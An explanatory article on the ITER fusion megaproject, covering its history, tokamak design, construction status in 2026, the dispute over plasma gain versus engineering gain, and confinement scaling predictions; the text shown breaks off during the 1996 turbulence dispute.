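# ITER: an international fusion megaproject built on incomplete plasma physics

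## What ITER is and how the project came about

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. The name originally stood for International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor. Seven members share the work and the cost: the European Union, China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. As host, Europe pays almost half of the construction cost and the other six split the rest equally, according to ITER (2026).

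ITER will not supply electricity to the grid. Its main aim is to produce a plasma (a gas so hot that the electrons have come off its atoms) that releases at least ten times as much fusion power as the heating systems put into it. The target is about 500 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, for at least 400 seconds according to Nuclear Engineering International. The other aim is industrial. In *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, the project's director-general, Barabaschi, describes ITER's role as moving fusion from science to industry, which requires the magnets, heating systems and exhaust parts of a future reactor to work together in one machine for the first time.

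### Fusion and the conditions it needs

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest reaction to start uses two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Deuterium is plentiful in water. Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of about twelve years, and hardly exists in nature, so a power plant would have to breed its own from lithium. ITER will test this only in small modules.

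Each reaction produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron carries four-fifths of the energy. Because it has no electric charge, magnetic fields cannot hold it, and it flies straight into the surrounding structure, where a power plant would collect its heat. The helium nucleus, or alpha particle, is charged, so the magnetic fields keep it in the plasma, where it passes its energy to the fuel through collisions. At 500 MW of fusion power, the alpha particles supply about 100 MW of heat, twice what ITER's external systems would then be adding. Physicists call a plasma heated mostly by its own reactions a burning plasma.

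Fusion requires three conditions at once. The plasma must be hot, because nuclei repel each other and only fast ones get close enough to fuse. *The Physics of ITER-FEAT* (Campbell, 2000), a set of slides on the present design, gives an average fuel temperature equivalent to about 93 million degrees Celsius, with the centre hotter still. The plasma must also be dense enough for the nuclei to meet often, although ITER's will hold only about 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, some 250,000 times fewer than the molecules in the same volume of air. Finally, the plasma must keep its heat, which turbulence and radiation constantly carry away.

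The measure of that last condition is the confinement time, the energy stored in the plasma divided by the power it loses. Campbell's figures allow a rough calculation for ITER. At 400 MW of fusion power, the value in the slides, alpha particles heat the plasma with 80 MW and external heating adds 40 MW. A steady plasma loses as much power as it receives, in this case 120 MW. The stored energy at the stated density, temperature and volume is about 340 megajoules, so the confinement time is around three seconds. If the plasma kept its heat for long enough, the alpha particles could cover all the losses alone and the operators could switch off the external heating. This state, called ignition, was once the goal of the project.

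### How a tokamak holds the plasma

No solid wall can hold matter at such temperatures, but charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines and cross them only slowly. A tokamak, which Soviet physicists developed in the 1950s, bends the field lines into a closed ring so that the particles have no end to escape from. ITER does this with three main sets of superconducting coils, whose sizes Barabaschi lists.

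Eighteen D-shaped toroidal field coils, each about 16.5 metres tall and weighing about 300 tonnes, stand around the ring like slices of an orange and produce the field that runs the long way round. This field is strongest near the central axis and weakens further out. It reaches up to 11.8 tesla at the coils and is 5.3 tesla in the middle of the plasma. In a simple ring-shaped field, this unevenness makes ions drift up or down and electrons drift the opposite way, and the charge that builds up pushes the plasma outwards into the wall.

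Twisting the field lines, so that each one winds between the top and the bottom of the ring, makes the drifts cancel. A tokamak gets the twist from a large electric current in the plasma, which is 15 million amperes (15 MA) in ITER. The central solenoid, a stack of six coil modules about 13 metres high in the hole of the ring, drives this current as one winding of a transformer drives current in another. This works only while the solenoid's own current is changing, and that current can change only so far. ITER will therefore run in pulses unless other methods of driving the plasma current, such as particle beams and microwaves, can take over. Campbell also lists operation with these other methods as an aim, at a lower gain of five.

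Six horizontal rings, the poloidal field coils, circle the outside of the machine. The largest is 24 metres across. The coils hold the plasma in position and pull it into a tall D shape, nearly twice as high as it is wide, which lets it carry more current. At full size, the plasma will have a major radius (the distance from the central axis to the middle of the plasma) of 6.2 metres and a volume of about 830 cubic metres.

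ITER's performance also depends on H-mode (high confinement), which German physicists discovered in 1982 on the ASDEX tokamak. When they raised the heating power past a threshold, turbulence at the edge of the plasma dropped abruptly, a thin insulating layer formed there, and the confinement time roughly doubled. The formula in Campbell's slides gives a threshold of about 49 MW for ITER, compared with the 73 MW of external heating planned at the time. But in H-mode the edge layer tends to break down in repeated bursts called edge-localised modes (ELMs), each of which throws heat and particles outwards.

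Two components absorb the heat and particles that leave the plasma. The first wall consists of armoured panels that line the chamber and face the plasma. The divertor sits at the bottom, where the magnetic field guides escaping particles onto tungsten targets. Pumps there remove the spent helium, which would otherwise dilute the fuel. The divertor's 54 segments must withstand heat of 10 to 20 MW per square metre, a load that Barabaschi calls unprecedented in conventional engineering. The vacuum vessel, a double-walled steel chamber that keeps air out, encloses both components. A larger vacuum container, the cryostat, surrounds the vessel and the magnets and helps keep the coils within a few degrees of absolute zero.

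### A failed start in 1958, and the Geneva summit

The idea that fusion was too big for one country is much older than ITER. In 1958 the Norwegian physicist Svein Rosseland called the fusion reactor a "super problem" that needed governments and laboratories around the world. He sat on the council of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, which tried to organise a joint effort, as *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) recounts from the archives. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had just declassified much of their fusion work, which showed that they had duplicated one another's methods and that none was close to a reactor. CERN's directors wanted a joint study with Euratom, the new atomic energy community of six European states. They also needed new work for their engineers, because CERN's first big accelerator was nearly finished.

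The CERN members outside Euratom blocked the first version of the plan. Britain was ahead of its neighbours in fusion, opposed Euratom and wanted only an informal survey. A wider study group, with American participants, eventually met. Its members exchanged reports and coordinated some projects, but did not set up a joint laboratory or programme. Britain built its own fusion centre at Culham, and John Adams, the accelerator engineer who had pushed the CERN plan hardest, became its first director. Hof argues that the pursuit of national advantage inside the international bodies undid the collaboration, even though the scientists were keen to talk.

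A joint machine needed political backing, which came in November 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan met in Geneva. The Soviet side proposed an international fusion project, and the two leaders endorsed cooperation on fusion in their joint statement. Physicists from the Soviet Union, the United States, Europe and Japan had already done some of the technical groundwork. Since 1978 they had met under the International Atomic Energy Agency to sketch a shared tokamak called INTOR. The same four parties worked on ITER's conceptual design from 1988 to 1990, and in 1992 they signed a six-year agreement for the engineering design, with Russia replacing the Soviet Union. The central design team worked in San Diego in California, Garching in Germany and Naka in Japan, while laboratories and companies in the participating countries built prototypes, including a model of the central solenoid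 and a full-size piece of the vacuum vessel.

### The 1998 design and its cheaper successor

The final design report of 1998 described a machine that would reach ignition and produce 1,500 MW of fusion power, at a price of a little under 6 billion US dollars in 1989 money. The parties accepted the engineering, but none was ready to pay for it. The United States left the project soon afterwards (it returned in 2003). Europe, Japan and Russia extended the design phase by three years and told the designers to produce a design that cost about half as much.

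The resulting design, which had the working name ITER-FEAT, is essentially the machine now being built in France. The designers presented an outline in 2000 and completed the design in 2001. The table compares it with its predecessor, and most of the figures for the new design come from Campbell.

| | 1998 design | Redesign of 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Ignition | Ten times the heating power |
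| Major radius | 8.1 m | 6.2 m |
| Plasma volume | about 2,000 m³ | 828 m³ |
| Plasma current | 21 MA | 15 MA |
| Field at plasma centre | 5.7 T | 5.3 T |
| Fusion power | 1,500 MW | 400 MW in 2000, 500 MW in the present goal |
| Neutron load on the wall | about 1 MW/m² | 0.47 MW/m² at 400 MW |
| Direct construction cost, 1989 dollars | just under 6 billion | about 2.8 billion |

The difference between 400 and 500 MW in the last column matters less than it seems to. According to Campbell, the machine could reach a gain of ten at a fusion power between 200 and 700 MW, if the plasma holds its heat as well as the standard formula predicts.

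Most of the saving came from making the machine smaller, but a smaller tokamak is worse at keeping its heat, so ignition was dropped as a goal. Campbell's list includes it only as a possibility that "should not be precluded". Controlled ignition, the slides' term for a gain of 50, would require a current of 17 MA, a confinement time about 20 per cent better than the formula gives, and a density above the usual limit for tokamaks. The plasma would also have to hold its heat well at that higher current, which brings it closer to instability. The lower neutron load was another concession, because it makes the machine a weaker test of how reactor materials and components withstand neutrons. Campbell thought enough remained for useful technology studies.

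The slides describe what physicists did not know when they settled the design. Extrapolation from existing machines suggested ELMs of about 10 megajoules each, enough to threaten the life of the divertor. How alpha particles would interact with ELMs was "conjectural". More experiments on smaller tokamaks could narrow some of these gaps, but not all. Existing machines could imitate either the core of ITER's plasma or its dense, strongly radiating edge, but Campbell argued that only a device of ITER's size could have both. This is a fair argument but an uncomfortable one for ITER's funders, because some of the knowledge needed to be sure of the design would come only from building it.

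The governments took five more years to commit themselves. China and Korea joined in 2003 and India in 2005, while Canada withdrew. France won the site after a long contest with Japan. The seven members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006. It came into force on 24 October 2007 and created the ITER Organization, the central body that designs, assembles and will operate the machine.

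### Where construction stands in late 2026

Nine wedge-shaped sector modules, each covering 40 degrees of the ring, make up the core of the tokamak. According to ITER, each module contains a 440-tonne sector of the vacuum vessel, two toroidal field coils, and thermal shield panels that keep the vessel's heat away from the cold magnets. The whole module weighs about 1,100 tonnes.

In the first attempt at assembly, crews lowered a complete module into the pit in May 2022, according to a lecture at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026), but later had to lift it out. The edges where welders would join the vessel sectors were out of shape, and corrosion had cracked the cooling pipes of the thermal shields. Both repair campaigns ended only in the summer of 2026. ITER's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026) reports that contractors removed about 11 kilometres of pipe and ground off a tonne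 of silver coating to repair the shields.

Installation has gone much better the second time. The first repaired module went into the pit in April 2025 and the sixth on 28 July 2026, almost six months ahead of the current schedule by ITER's account. The seventh, installed on 25 and 26 November, was the first that had to fit between two modules already in place. Its tightest sideways clearance was 48 millimetres, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), which relays the ITER Organization's own report. The seven modules leave an 80-degree gap in the ring.

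World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported that the ninth and last vessel sector arrived at the ITER site on 5 October. Korea made four of the sectors and Europe made five, and the European sectors took sixteen years and 750 kilometres of welding, according to the Italian news site Genova24.

ITER said in July that it expected to place the last module by mid-2027. By November, its assembly manager, Jens Reich, was talking about early spring, Voltgrid News reports. The pace so far fits the July estimate better. The first six modules went in about three months apart and the seventh took four, and at that rate the ninth and last would go in between late May and late July.

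Closing the ring of modules still leaves work to do before the tokamak can operate. Welders have to join the nine sectors into one airtight vessel. Preparations have begun, and by September three sectors rested on their permanent supports. The neighbouring sectors barely moved during the transfers. The central solenoid was still being assembled when the project's governing council met in June (ITER, 2026). Factories are still making the divertor and the first wall, which come after the vessel. Under the present plan, the first research plasmas follow in 2034, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel on which the 500 MW goal depends, follows in 2039, according to Channel 24's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*, a Ukrainian report based on ITER's newsletter.

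## Plasma gain and engineering gain

ITER's target is to produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating power delivered to the plasma. This ratio, called plasma gain, leaves out the electricity that runs the heating systems, refrigerators and pumps. Engineering gain accounts for that electricity. Public statements about ITER often confused the two, which led to a long dispute over what its promoters had promised.

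### Breakeven, burning plasma and ignition

The plasma gain, Q, is the fusion power divided by the external heating power delivered to the plasma. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, call it scientific gain and measure the heating power where it enters the vacuum vessel. A tokamak plasma absorbs about 90 per cent of that power. Fuel gain is calculated using only the absorbed power, so it is slightly higher. Papers on magnetic fusion often use Q for either ratio.

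Scientific breakeven is Q = 1, where the plasma releases as much fusion power as the heating systems deliver to it. A plasma at breakeven is still a long way from keeping itself hot. Only the alpha particles heat it, and they carry a fifth of the energy from deuterium-tritium (DT) reactions, 3.5 of every 17.6 million electronvolts. If the external heating power is P, the fusion power is Q × P and the alpha heating is Q × P / 5, so the alpha particles' share of all the heating is

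(Q/5) / (Q/5 + 1) = Q / (Q + 5).

This share is one sixth at breakeven. It reaches a half at Q = 5, where a burning plasma begins, and two thirds at ITER's target of Q = 10. It is 91 per cent at Q = 50, which Campbell's slides call controlled ignition. The formula assumes that the plasma absorbs all the external heating and keeps all its alpha particles.

Q is infinite at ignition in the strict sense, with the external heating switched off. Laser fusion researchers use the word more loosely. A 1997 report by the US National Academies defined ignition as more fusion energy than laser energy, which requires only Q > 1. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, passed that mark in December 2022 with a gain of 1.5. It reached 4.13 in April 2025, according to *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025). No tokamak in the paper's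 tables has reached breakeven.

Engineering gain is the electric power a plant produces divided by the electric power it consumes. At a value of 1 the plant can just run itself and has nothing to sell. The link to Q takes two efficiencies. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the electricity the plant consumes ends up as heating power in the plasma, and that the turbine turns a fraction *b* of the heat it receives into electricity. Every megawatt of heating then costs 1/*a* megawatts of electricity and sends Q + 1 megawatts of heat to the turbine, so

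engineering gain = *a* × *b* × (Q + 1).

Wurzel and Hsu subtract the plant's own consumption first, so their figure is lower by one and their break-even point is zero. They give typical values of 0.7 for *a* in magnetic fusion and 0.4 for *b* with a steam turbine. With those values, a plant could power itself at a Q of 2.6, and at Q = 10 it would produce three times the electricity it consumed. ITER's ratio would be far lower because its *a* is much lower.

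### JET's records

JET, the Joint European Torus at Culham in England, achieved the highest gain of any tokamak. The table gives its three best-known DT results. The figures come from Wurzel and Hsu, and the alpha share follows from the formula above.

| Year | Fusion power | External heating | Q | Fusion energy in the pulse | Alpha share of heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 16 MW | 26 MW | 0.62–0.63 | 14 MJ | 11% |
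| 2021 | 10 MW | 31 MW | 0.33 | 59 MJ | 6% |
| 2023 | 13 MW | 35 MW | 0.37 | 69 MJ | 7% |

The 1997 pulse released less energy than 16 MW would deliver in a second. In the later campaigns the physicists sought long pulses and ITER-like operating conditions rather than a higher gain, and got about five times the energy at little more than half the gain. Many accounts put the 1997 gain at 0.67, which would raise the alpha share to 12 per cent. On either figure, external systems did nearly all the heating. ITER is meant to increase the alpha share from about an eighth to two thirds, a much bigger change in plasma behaviour than the rise in Q from 0.67 to 10 may suggest.

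### ITER's energy account

To put 50 MW into the plasma, ITER's microwave sources and particle beams must draw far more than 50 MW from the grid. The Japanese group behind the JT-60 tokamak published an unusually frank account of this, which the American journalist Steven Krivit reproduces in *ITER Power Values* (2018). The group estimated that the heating systems are about 40 per cent efficient and so need 125 MW of electricity, and that ITER would consume about 200 MW in total during a pulse.

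Much of the rest goes into cooling. According to Barabaschi, the cryogenic plant can remove 75 kilowatts of heat at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero. Even a perfect refrigerator would need about 65 watts of electricity to move each watt of heat from that temperature to room temperature, or 5 MW in all, and real ones need several times as much. Pumps must also circulate the water that carries heat away from the plasma and the equipment. Cooling water and cryogenics together take about 80 per cent of the site's steady supply, according to the ITER Organization's *Power supply* page. The network that delivers this supply is rated at 120 MW, according to US ITER's *Steady State Electrical Network* (2026), and a separate network feeds the magnets and the heating systems.

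Krivit's own total is 300 MW. *ITER's net loss* (Krivit, 2023), a letter to the magazine Physics Today, splits it into 150 MW for heating and at least 150 MW for the rest of the plant. Krivit first got the total from three fusion physicists, including Steven Cowley, a former head of Britain's fusion laboratory, and later found it in the record of a 2001 hearing in the German parliament.

ITER's figures fit a power demand of 300 MW better than 200 MW. The 120 MW network and 125 MW for heating add up to 245 MW, before any power for the magnets, although the network's rating is a maximum and actual consumption may be lower. *Feeding the beast*, a text on the website of the Polish plasma institute IFPiLM, puts ITER's average demand at three to four times the 100 MW that the nearby French tokamak Tore Supra drew for a pulse. The ITER Organization expects peaks of up to 620 MW, lasting up to 30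 seconds.

ITER has no turbine and will make no electricity. The JT-60 group gave several reasons for this. The pulses are too irregular for commercial use, low-temperature coolant makes the machine easier to license and lets the builders use familiar steels, and leaving out the power plant saves money. The group also expected some test modules to have small steam turbines, but their output of around 1 MW would hardly have changed the energy balance.

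Neutrons set off further reactions in the material around the plasma, which add about 20 per cent to the 500 MW of fusion power, for a total of about 600 MW of heat. A full-size turbine that converted a third of this heat would return 200 MW of electricity. The table compares the two accounts. The JT-60 group's figure for the rest of the plant and Krivit's turbine output are calculated from their other numbers.

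| During a 500 MW pulse | JT-60 group | Krivit |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for heating the plasma | 125 MW | 150 MW |
| Electricity for the rest of the plant | 75 MW | at least 150 MW |
| Total consumption | 200 MW | at least 300 MW |
| Output of a hypothetical turbine | 200 MW | about 220 MW |
| Net electricity | about zero | a loss of at least 80 MW |
| Engineering gain | about 1 | about 0.7 |

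Krivit's letter starts from a turbine output of 170 MW, a third of the fusion power alone, which would make the loss 130 MW. His figure of "80 MWe, at best" is correct only if the turbine also receives the extra heat from neutron reactions and the 50 MW of heating power. Including them is reasonable, since the heating power also leaves the plasma as heat.

Both accounts cover only the minutes when the plasma burns. If ITER ran one 400-second pulse every half hour, the turbine would return about 22 megawatt-hours per cycle. At 110 MW, the ITER Organization's lowest figure for the site's demand, the plant would use 55 megawatt-hours in the same half hour, excluding plasma heating. The ITER Organization's *The balance of power* estimates a future electricity bill of 2.5 million euros a month at 50 euros per megawatt-hour, which implies a lower average demand of about 70 MW. At that rate, the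 plant would use about 34 megawatt-hours per half hour, still more than the turbine would return.

### The dispute over "ten times the energy"

Krivit came to the subject through JET. *A fusion experiment promised to be the next step*, a report by the Philadelphia public radio station WHYY, recounts that he had mistaken JET's 67 per cent for the efficiency of the whole machine. He then asked JET's scientists how much of the electricity JET used it would have returned, and the answer was about 1 per cent. JET's 16 MW of heat would have made only about 5 MW of electricity, while its copper magnets, unlike ITER's superconducting ones, needed enormous power.

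In October 2017, the website New Energy Times criticized ITER, arguing that "fusion power" had a double meaning. It said insiders understood the term to mean the output of the plasma while everyone else understood it to mean the output of the reactor, and that this confusion had misled journalists, scientists and elected officials for years.

There is good evidence that the false version circulated widely and that some of it came from ITER itself. In April 2008, ITER spokesman Neil Calder trained the organization's international public relations team with the line "Input power 50 MW - output power 500 MW", according to New Energy Times' *Public Communications by Fusion Representatives*. Krivit (2019) collected more examples in a letter to the European Commission. The Commission had written that ITER would produce significantly more energy than it took to operate the machine, which is wrong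 under any calculation that converts the heat to its electrical equivalent. The European Parliament's research service, which briefs legislators, had written of 500 MW from "50 MW of input power". In 2003 the New York Times had reported that the output would meet the needs of about 140,000 homes. A UK Atomic Energy Authority statement was more accurate in saying that the output would be ten times the power required to heat the plasma, but it also called this "net power".

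The ITER Organization corrected itself slowly and unevenly. The official 2001 design report correctly described 500 MW of fusion power with 50 MW of injected auxiliary power. In January 2017 the ITER Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2017) also referred correctly to fusion power, but the home page still carried the tenfold claim in its misleading form, as Krivit shows. Reporterre (2021), a French environmental news site, found the claim of 50 MW in and 500 MW out on ITER's website and on a visitor panel in June 2021. That autumn the organization confirmed that ITER was not designed to produce net power, according to Krivit (2021), and by 2023 Krivit accepted that it had "until only recently" explained the distinction poorly.

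Looser wording has continued to appear. In the original version of a July 2024 press release, the ITER Organization (2024) said that a commercial plant with a slightly larger plasma chamber would produce "10-15 times more electrical power", although ITER will produce no electricity. QST, Japan's Domestic Agency for ITER, still describes the goal in *What is "The ITER Project"* as ten times more fusion energy than "energy input".

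Defenders of the tenfold figure have a strong case that Q is the right measure for a physics experiment. Q depends on how well the plasma absorbs heat, holds it and fuses, not on the efficiency of microwave sources or water pumps, which engineers can improve later. Wurzel and Hsu consider Q the better measure of a fusion concept's remaining physics risk. The JT-60 group likewise described a machine with zero net power as "the minimum required for a convincing proof of principle". These arguments justify choosing Q as ITER's goal, but they do not excuse telling the public that the machine needs only 50 MW.

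Some of the critics' statements also go too far. Michel Claessens, another former ITER spokesman, told the newspaper Le Canard enchaîné that it was "completely wrong" to promise ten times the power injected. If "injected" means injected into the plasma, that promise is ITER's goal. He added that ITER would consume as much power as it generated, which is true only if the output is counted as electricity, after a turbine has converted the heat. Fusion power divided by all the electricity drawn from the grid, which Wurzel and Hsu call wall-plug gain, would be about 1.7 on Krivit's total and 2.5 on the Japanese one. Both would exceed the gain of 1 whose first demonstration they regard as fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the site of the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

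Krivit also wrote that the 300 MW figure was hidden. It was hard to find, and he says ITER's director-general and spokesman did not supply it when he asked in 2017. But he acknowledges that the JT-60 group had put the zero-net-power account on a public website.

The evidence for deliberate deception is weaker still. When Krivit interviewed Calder in 2020, Calder did not know his message had been wrong, and said senior staff had told him the reactor would consume 50 MW. It is also unclear how much the slogan helped ITER win funding. WHYY's *Why the nuclear fusion ‘net energy gain’ is more hype than breakthrough* says that such claims helped convince governments to fund ITER. Some officials may well have believed them, but press cuttings cannot show what ministers relied on, and the design that members signed up to in 2006 had an accurate official objective.

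### From a gain of ten to a power plant

Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is that Q multiplied by the efficiency *a* should be at least 10 in a practical plant. They expect *a* to exceed 0.5 in magnetic fusion, so Q would need to be about 20. At Q = 10, ITER's product would be only 1.7 to 2.5, because it needs 200 to 300 MW of electricity to supply 50 MW of heating. A practical plant would therefore need both a higher Q and much less electricity per megawatt of heating.

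ITER would be closer to a power plant in its physics than in these numbers. At Q = 20, alpha particles supply 80 per cent of the heating, compared with 67 per cent at Q = 10 and 12 per cent in JET. If ITER reaches its goal, physicists will have seen whether a plasma that mostly heats itself stays stable and controllable for minutes at a time, and they will have completed most of the step to a power plant's plasma. This is the best argument for the machine, and it does not depend on producing net electricity.

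ITER will burn plasma for too little time to show much about how materials age in a reactor. In *The 2024 New Baseline ITER Research Plan*, by Yoon, Deshpande and colleagues, the most intensive operation in the first DT phase is one 250 MW pulse every 30 minutes, with a burn of at least 300 seconds, so the plasma would burn for about a sixth of the time. That whole phase, five campaigns of 16 months each, is limited to 3.5 × 10²⁵ neutrons, or about 55 hours of burning at 500 MW. The limit for ITER's lifetime is 3 × 10²⁷ neutrons, or six and a half months of burning at the same power. Barabaschi says a commercial plant must deliver power 70 to 80 per cent of the time, so it would exceed ITER's lifetime total of burning in its first year.

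ITER also will not show whether a power plant can breed enough tritium to fuel itself. A plant with 2,000 MW of fusion power would burn about 110 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous running, and would have to breed all of it in a lithium blanket around the plasma. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and yields one neutron, but some neutrons escape or are absorbed by steel. The blanket therefore needs a material such as lead that multiplies neutrons, and it must breed well over one tritium nucleus for every one burned. The blanket and shielding typically need a combined thickness of about 1.3 metres, more than ITER has. Barabaschi, who leads ITER, writes that no existing blanket design breeds enough tritium, fits within ITER's dimensions and survives its full range of operating conditions.

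Choosing a coolant is no easier. Magnetic fields disturb the flow of liquid metals, molten salt corrodes its container, and helium is poor at removing intense heat and stopping neutrons. Barabaschi prefers water, but it is unsafe next to pure lithium, so the lithium would have to be in a ceramic or an oxide. The test modules at two of ITER's ports should show whether particular designs work on a small scale, but they won't show that a plant can fuel itself.

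Nobody can enter a fusion reactor once neutrons have made it radioactive, so robots must replace the blanket and the divertor. They must work quickly, because the failure of one subsystem can stop the whole plant. A plant would also have to remove more heat than ITER, and Barabaschi sees no robust solution for that yet. He admits that ITER's cost has been disappointing, at nearly ten times what widespread use would require, though he attributes part of the excess to politics and to how the members organised the project.

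## Predicting ITER from smaller machines

ITER can reach a plasma gain of ten only if its plasma keeps its heat for close to four seconds. When the designers chose the machine's size, they could not predict from theory whether it would do so.

Turbulence causes most of the heat loss in a tokamak. The steep drop in temperature from the centre to the edge drives small eddies, which carry hot plasma outwards and cooler plasma inwards. Physicists knew the equations for this motion, but the computers of the 1990s could not solve them for a whole plasma. In July 1996, *Breakthroughs in Understanding Tokamak Plasma Turbulence*, by Dorland, Kotschenreuther and colleagues, claimed real progress on the core of the plasma but said that a fundamental theory of turbulence did not yet exist. ITER's designers therefore relied on a scaling law, a formula fitted to measurements from smaller tokamaks.

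### The formula

The earliest version described ordinary low-confinement plasmas, known as L-mode. *Scalings for Tokamak Energy Confinement* (1990) offered it as a basis for ITER's design. There was no complete H-mode database yet, and the paper reported only that H-mode plasmas in ASDEX and JET kept their heat a little over twice as long as the L-mode formula predicted. Physicists then collected H-mode results from more machines. Campbell plots nine tokamaks against the formula that became ITER's design rule, IPB98(y,2). Hawryluk, Campbell and colleagues (2009), in *Principal physics developments evaluated in the ITER design review*, write it as

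τ = 0.0562 × H × I^0.93 × B^0.15 × n^0.41 × P^−0.69 × R^1.97 × M^0.19 × κ^0.78 × ε^0.58

where τ is the confinement time in seconds. H is 1 for a plasma that behaves like the average of the database, and a higher value means better confinement. The table defines the other terms and gives ITER's values, mostly from Campbell. The last column is each value raised to its exponent.

| Term | Meaning | ITER | Exponent | Factor |
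|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | plasma current, MA | 15 | 0.93 | 12.4 |
| B | magnetic field at the plasma centre, tesla | 5.3 | 0.15 | 1.28 |
| n | electron density, 10¹⁹ per cubic metre | 10.1 | 0.41 | 2.58 |
| P | power the plasma loses, MW | 79 | −0.69 | 0.049 |
| R | major radius, metres | 6.2 | 1.97 | 36.4 |
| M | average mass of the fuel nuclei, atomic units | 2.5 | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| κ | elongation, the plasma's cross-section divided by that of a circle of the same width | 1.7 | 0.78 | 1.51 |
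| ε | half-width of the plasma divided by R | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The exponents come from statistics, not from a theory of turbulence. Size has the largest effect, and doubling the major radius almost quadruples the confinement time if everything else stays equal. More heating makes the plasma more turbulent, which shortens the confinement time. Doubling the heating power shortens it by 38 per cent, so the stored energy rises by only 24 per cent.

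### From the confinement time to a gain of ten

In Campbell's reference case, alpha particles heat the plasma with 80 MW and external systems add 40 MW. Not all of these 120 MW have to pass through the edge of the plasma, since some leave the core as radiation. Hawryluk and colleagues estimate that about 79 MW cross the edge. Multiplying 0.0562 by the factors in the table gives a confinement time of 3.85 seconds, and their own figure is 3.8. (The earlier rough estimate of three seconds was shorter because it counted all 120 MW as a loss.)

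A loss of 79 MW and a confinement time of 3.85 seconds imply a stored energy of about 300 megajoules, roughly a tenth less than the 340 megajoules used in that earlier estimate. At ITER's density and volume, this gives an average temperature of around 90 million degrees, close to the value in Campbell's slides. Under these conditions the fuel releases about 400 MW of fusion power, and alpha particles deposit 80 MW of that in the plasma. The external systems must supply the remaining 40 MW of heating, so the fusion power is about ten times the external heating.

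The result is very sensitive to confinement. Suppose ITER's plasma stored 10 per cent less energy than the formula predicts at every level of power. Because stored energy rises so slowly with power, holding the same 300 megajoules would take 40 per cent more power across the edge, or 111 MW. The alpha heating would not change, so the external systems would have to supply the extra 32 MW. The gain at 400 MW of fusion power would fall from 10 to 5.6.

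An error of that size would not be unusual. *Advanced scenarios for ITER operation* gives a predicted confinement time of 3.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 14 per cent and a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 28 per cent. By the same calculation, a shortfall of one standard deviation would reduce the gain at 400 MW to about 4.5, just below the level at which a burning plasma begins.

### Sensitivity to the design, and two further limits

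Hawryluk and colleagues examined a different risk, that the machine itself might fall slightly short of its specification. The project had to finalise the requirements for the toroidal field coils and the vacuum vessel before members ordered them. The study took the scaling law as correct and varied the design values:

- With the magnetic field and the plasma current both 10 per cent lower, the gain fell from about 10 to about 6 and the confinement time to 3.3 seconds.
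- With the elongation 10 per cent lower, and the current reduced to keep the plasma equally stable, the gain again fell to about 6.
- With the current raised from 15 to 17 MA, the gain rose to about 20.

Current has such a strong effect partly because it sets how dense the plasma can be. Above a certain density, tokamak plasmas tend to lose confinement or collapse. The usual estimate of this density, the Greenwald limit, is the plasma current divided by the area of a circle whose radius is the plasma's half-width. For ITER the limit is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, and the design assumes 85 per cent of it. A machine with 10 per cent less current must therefore run at 10 per cent lower density, which reduces both the confinement time and the fusion rate. Running ITER at 17 MA would increase both, but it would also make disruptions more likely and their forces larger, so the standard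 plan does not include it.

The formula also assumes that the plasma is in H-mode, which requires enough power to cross the plasma's edge. By 2009, Hawryluk and colleagues had used a newer analysis of the data to put this threshold at about 70 MW, up from Campbell's 49 MW. They expected 79 MW to cross the edge, which leaves a thin margin, but they note that this comparison may be too pessimistic because they subtracted radiation from ITER's power while the threshold database did not. If the plasma dropped back into L-mode, its confinement time would roughly halve. Even staying just above the threshold could cause a type of ELM that weakens confinement.

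A denser plasma fuses faster, but it also needs more power to reach H-mode. ITER therefore has to operate between the H-mode power threshold and the density limit. Hawryluk and colleagues saw some hope of widening this range, because ITER will inject much of its fuel as frozen pellets, which may allow a higher density than gas fuelling does.

### The turbulence dispute of 1996

Two physicists at the University of Texas, William Dorland and Michael Kotschenreuther, challenged the prediction for the earlier, larger ITER design. With colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere, they had built a model of heat loss from computer simulations of turbulence, without adjusting any parameters to fit experiments. Their paper, *First Principles Calculations of Tokamak Energy Transport*, compared the model with plasmas from JET and three other large tokamaks. In the part of the core where their theory applied,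 the predicted temperature gradients averaged 1.08 times the measured ones, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

In the model, turbulence stays weak until the temperature falls too steeply towards the edge. Beyond this critical gradient, turbulence grows so fast that most of the extra heat leaks out and the profile hardly steepens. The critical gradient is proportional to the local temperature, so the central temperature is a fixed multiple of the temperature just inside the edge. In H-mode, an insulating layer at the edge creates a temperature step, called the pedestal, which raises the whole profile. If the pedestal were half as hot, the centre would be roughly half as hot too.

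The Texas group expected a poor pedestal in ITER. They argued that the thickness of the insulating layer is only some multiple of the ion gyroradius, the radius of the spirals that ions trace around the field lines. Relative to the size of the machine, ITER's gyroradius is much smaller than in existing tokamaks. Instabilities limit how steeply the pressure can rise across the layer, so a relatively thinner layer supports a lower pedestal. Using the model for the core and this argument for the edge, they calculated a confinement time of about 3.4 seconds, compared with 6 seconds in the project's design report. They added that the gain would be only about 1 if confinement fell all the way to L-mode levels.

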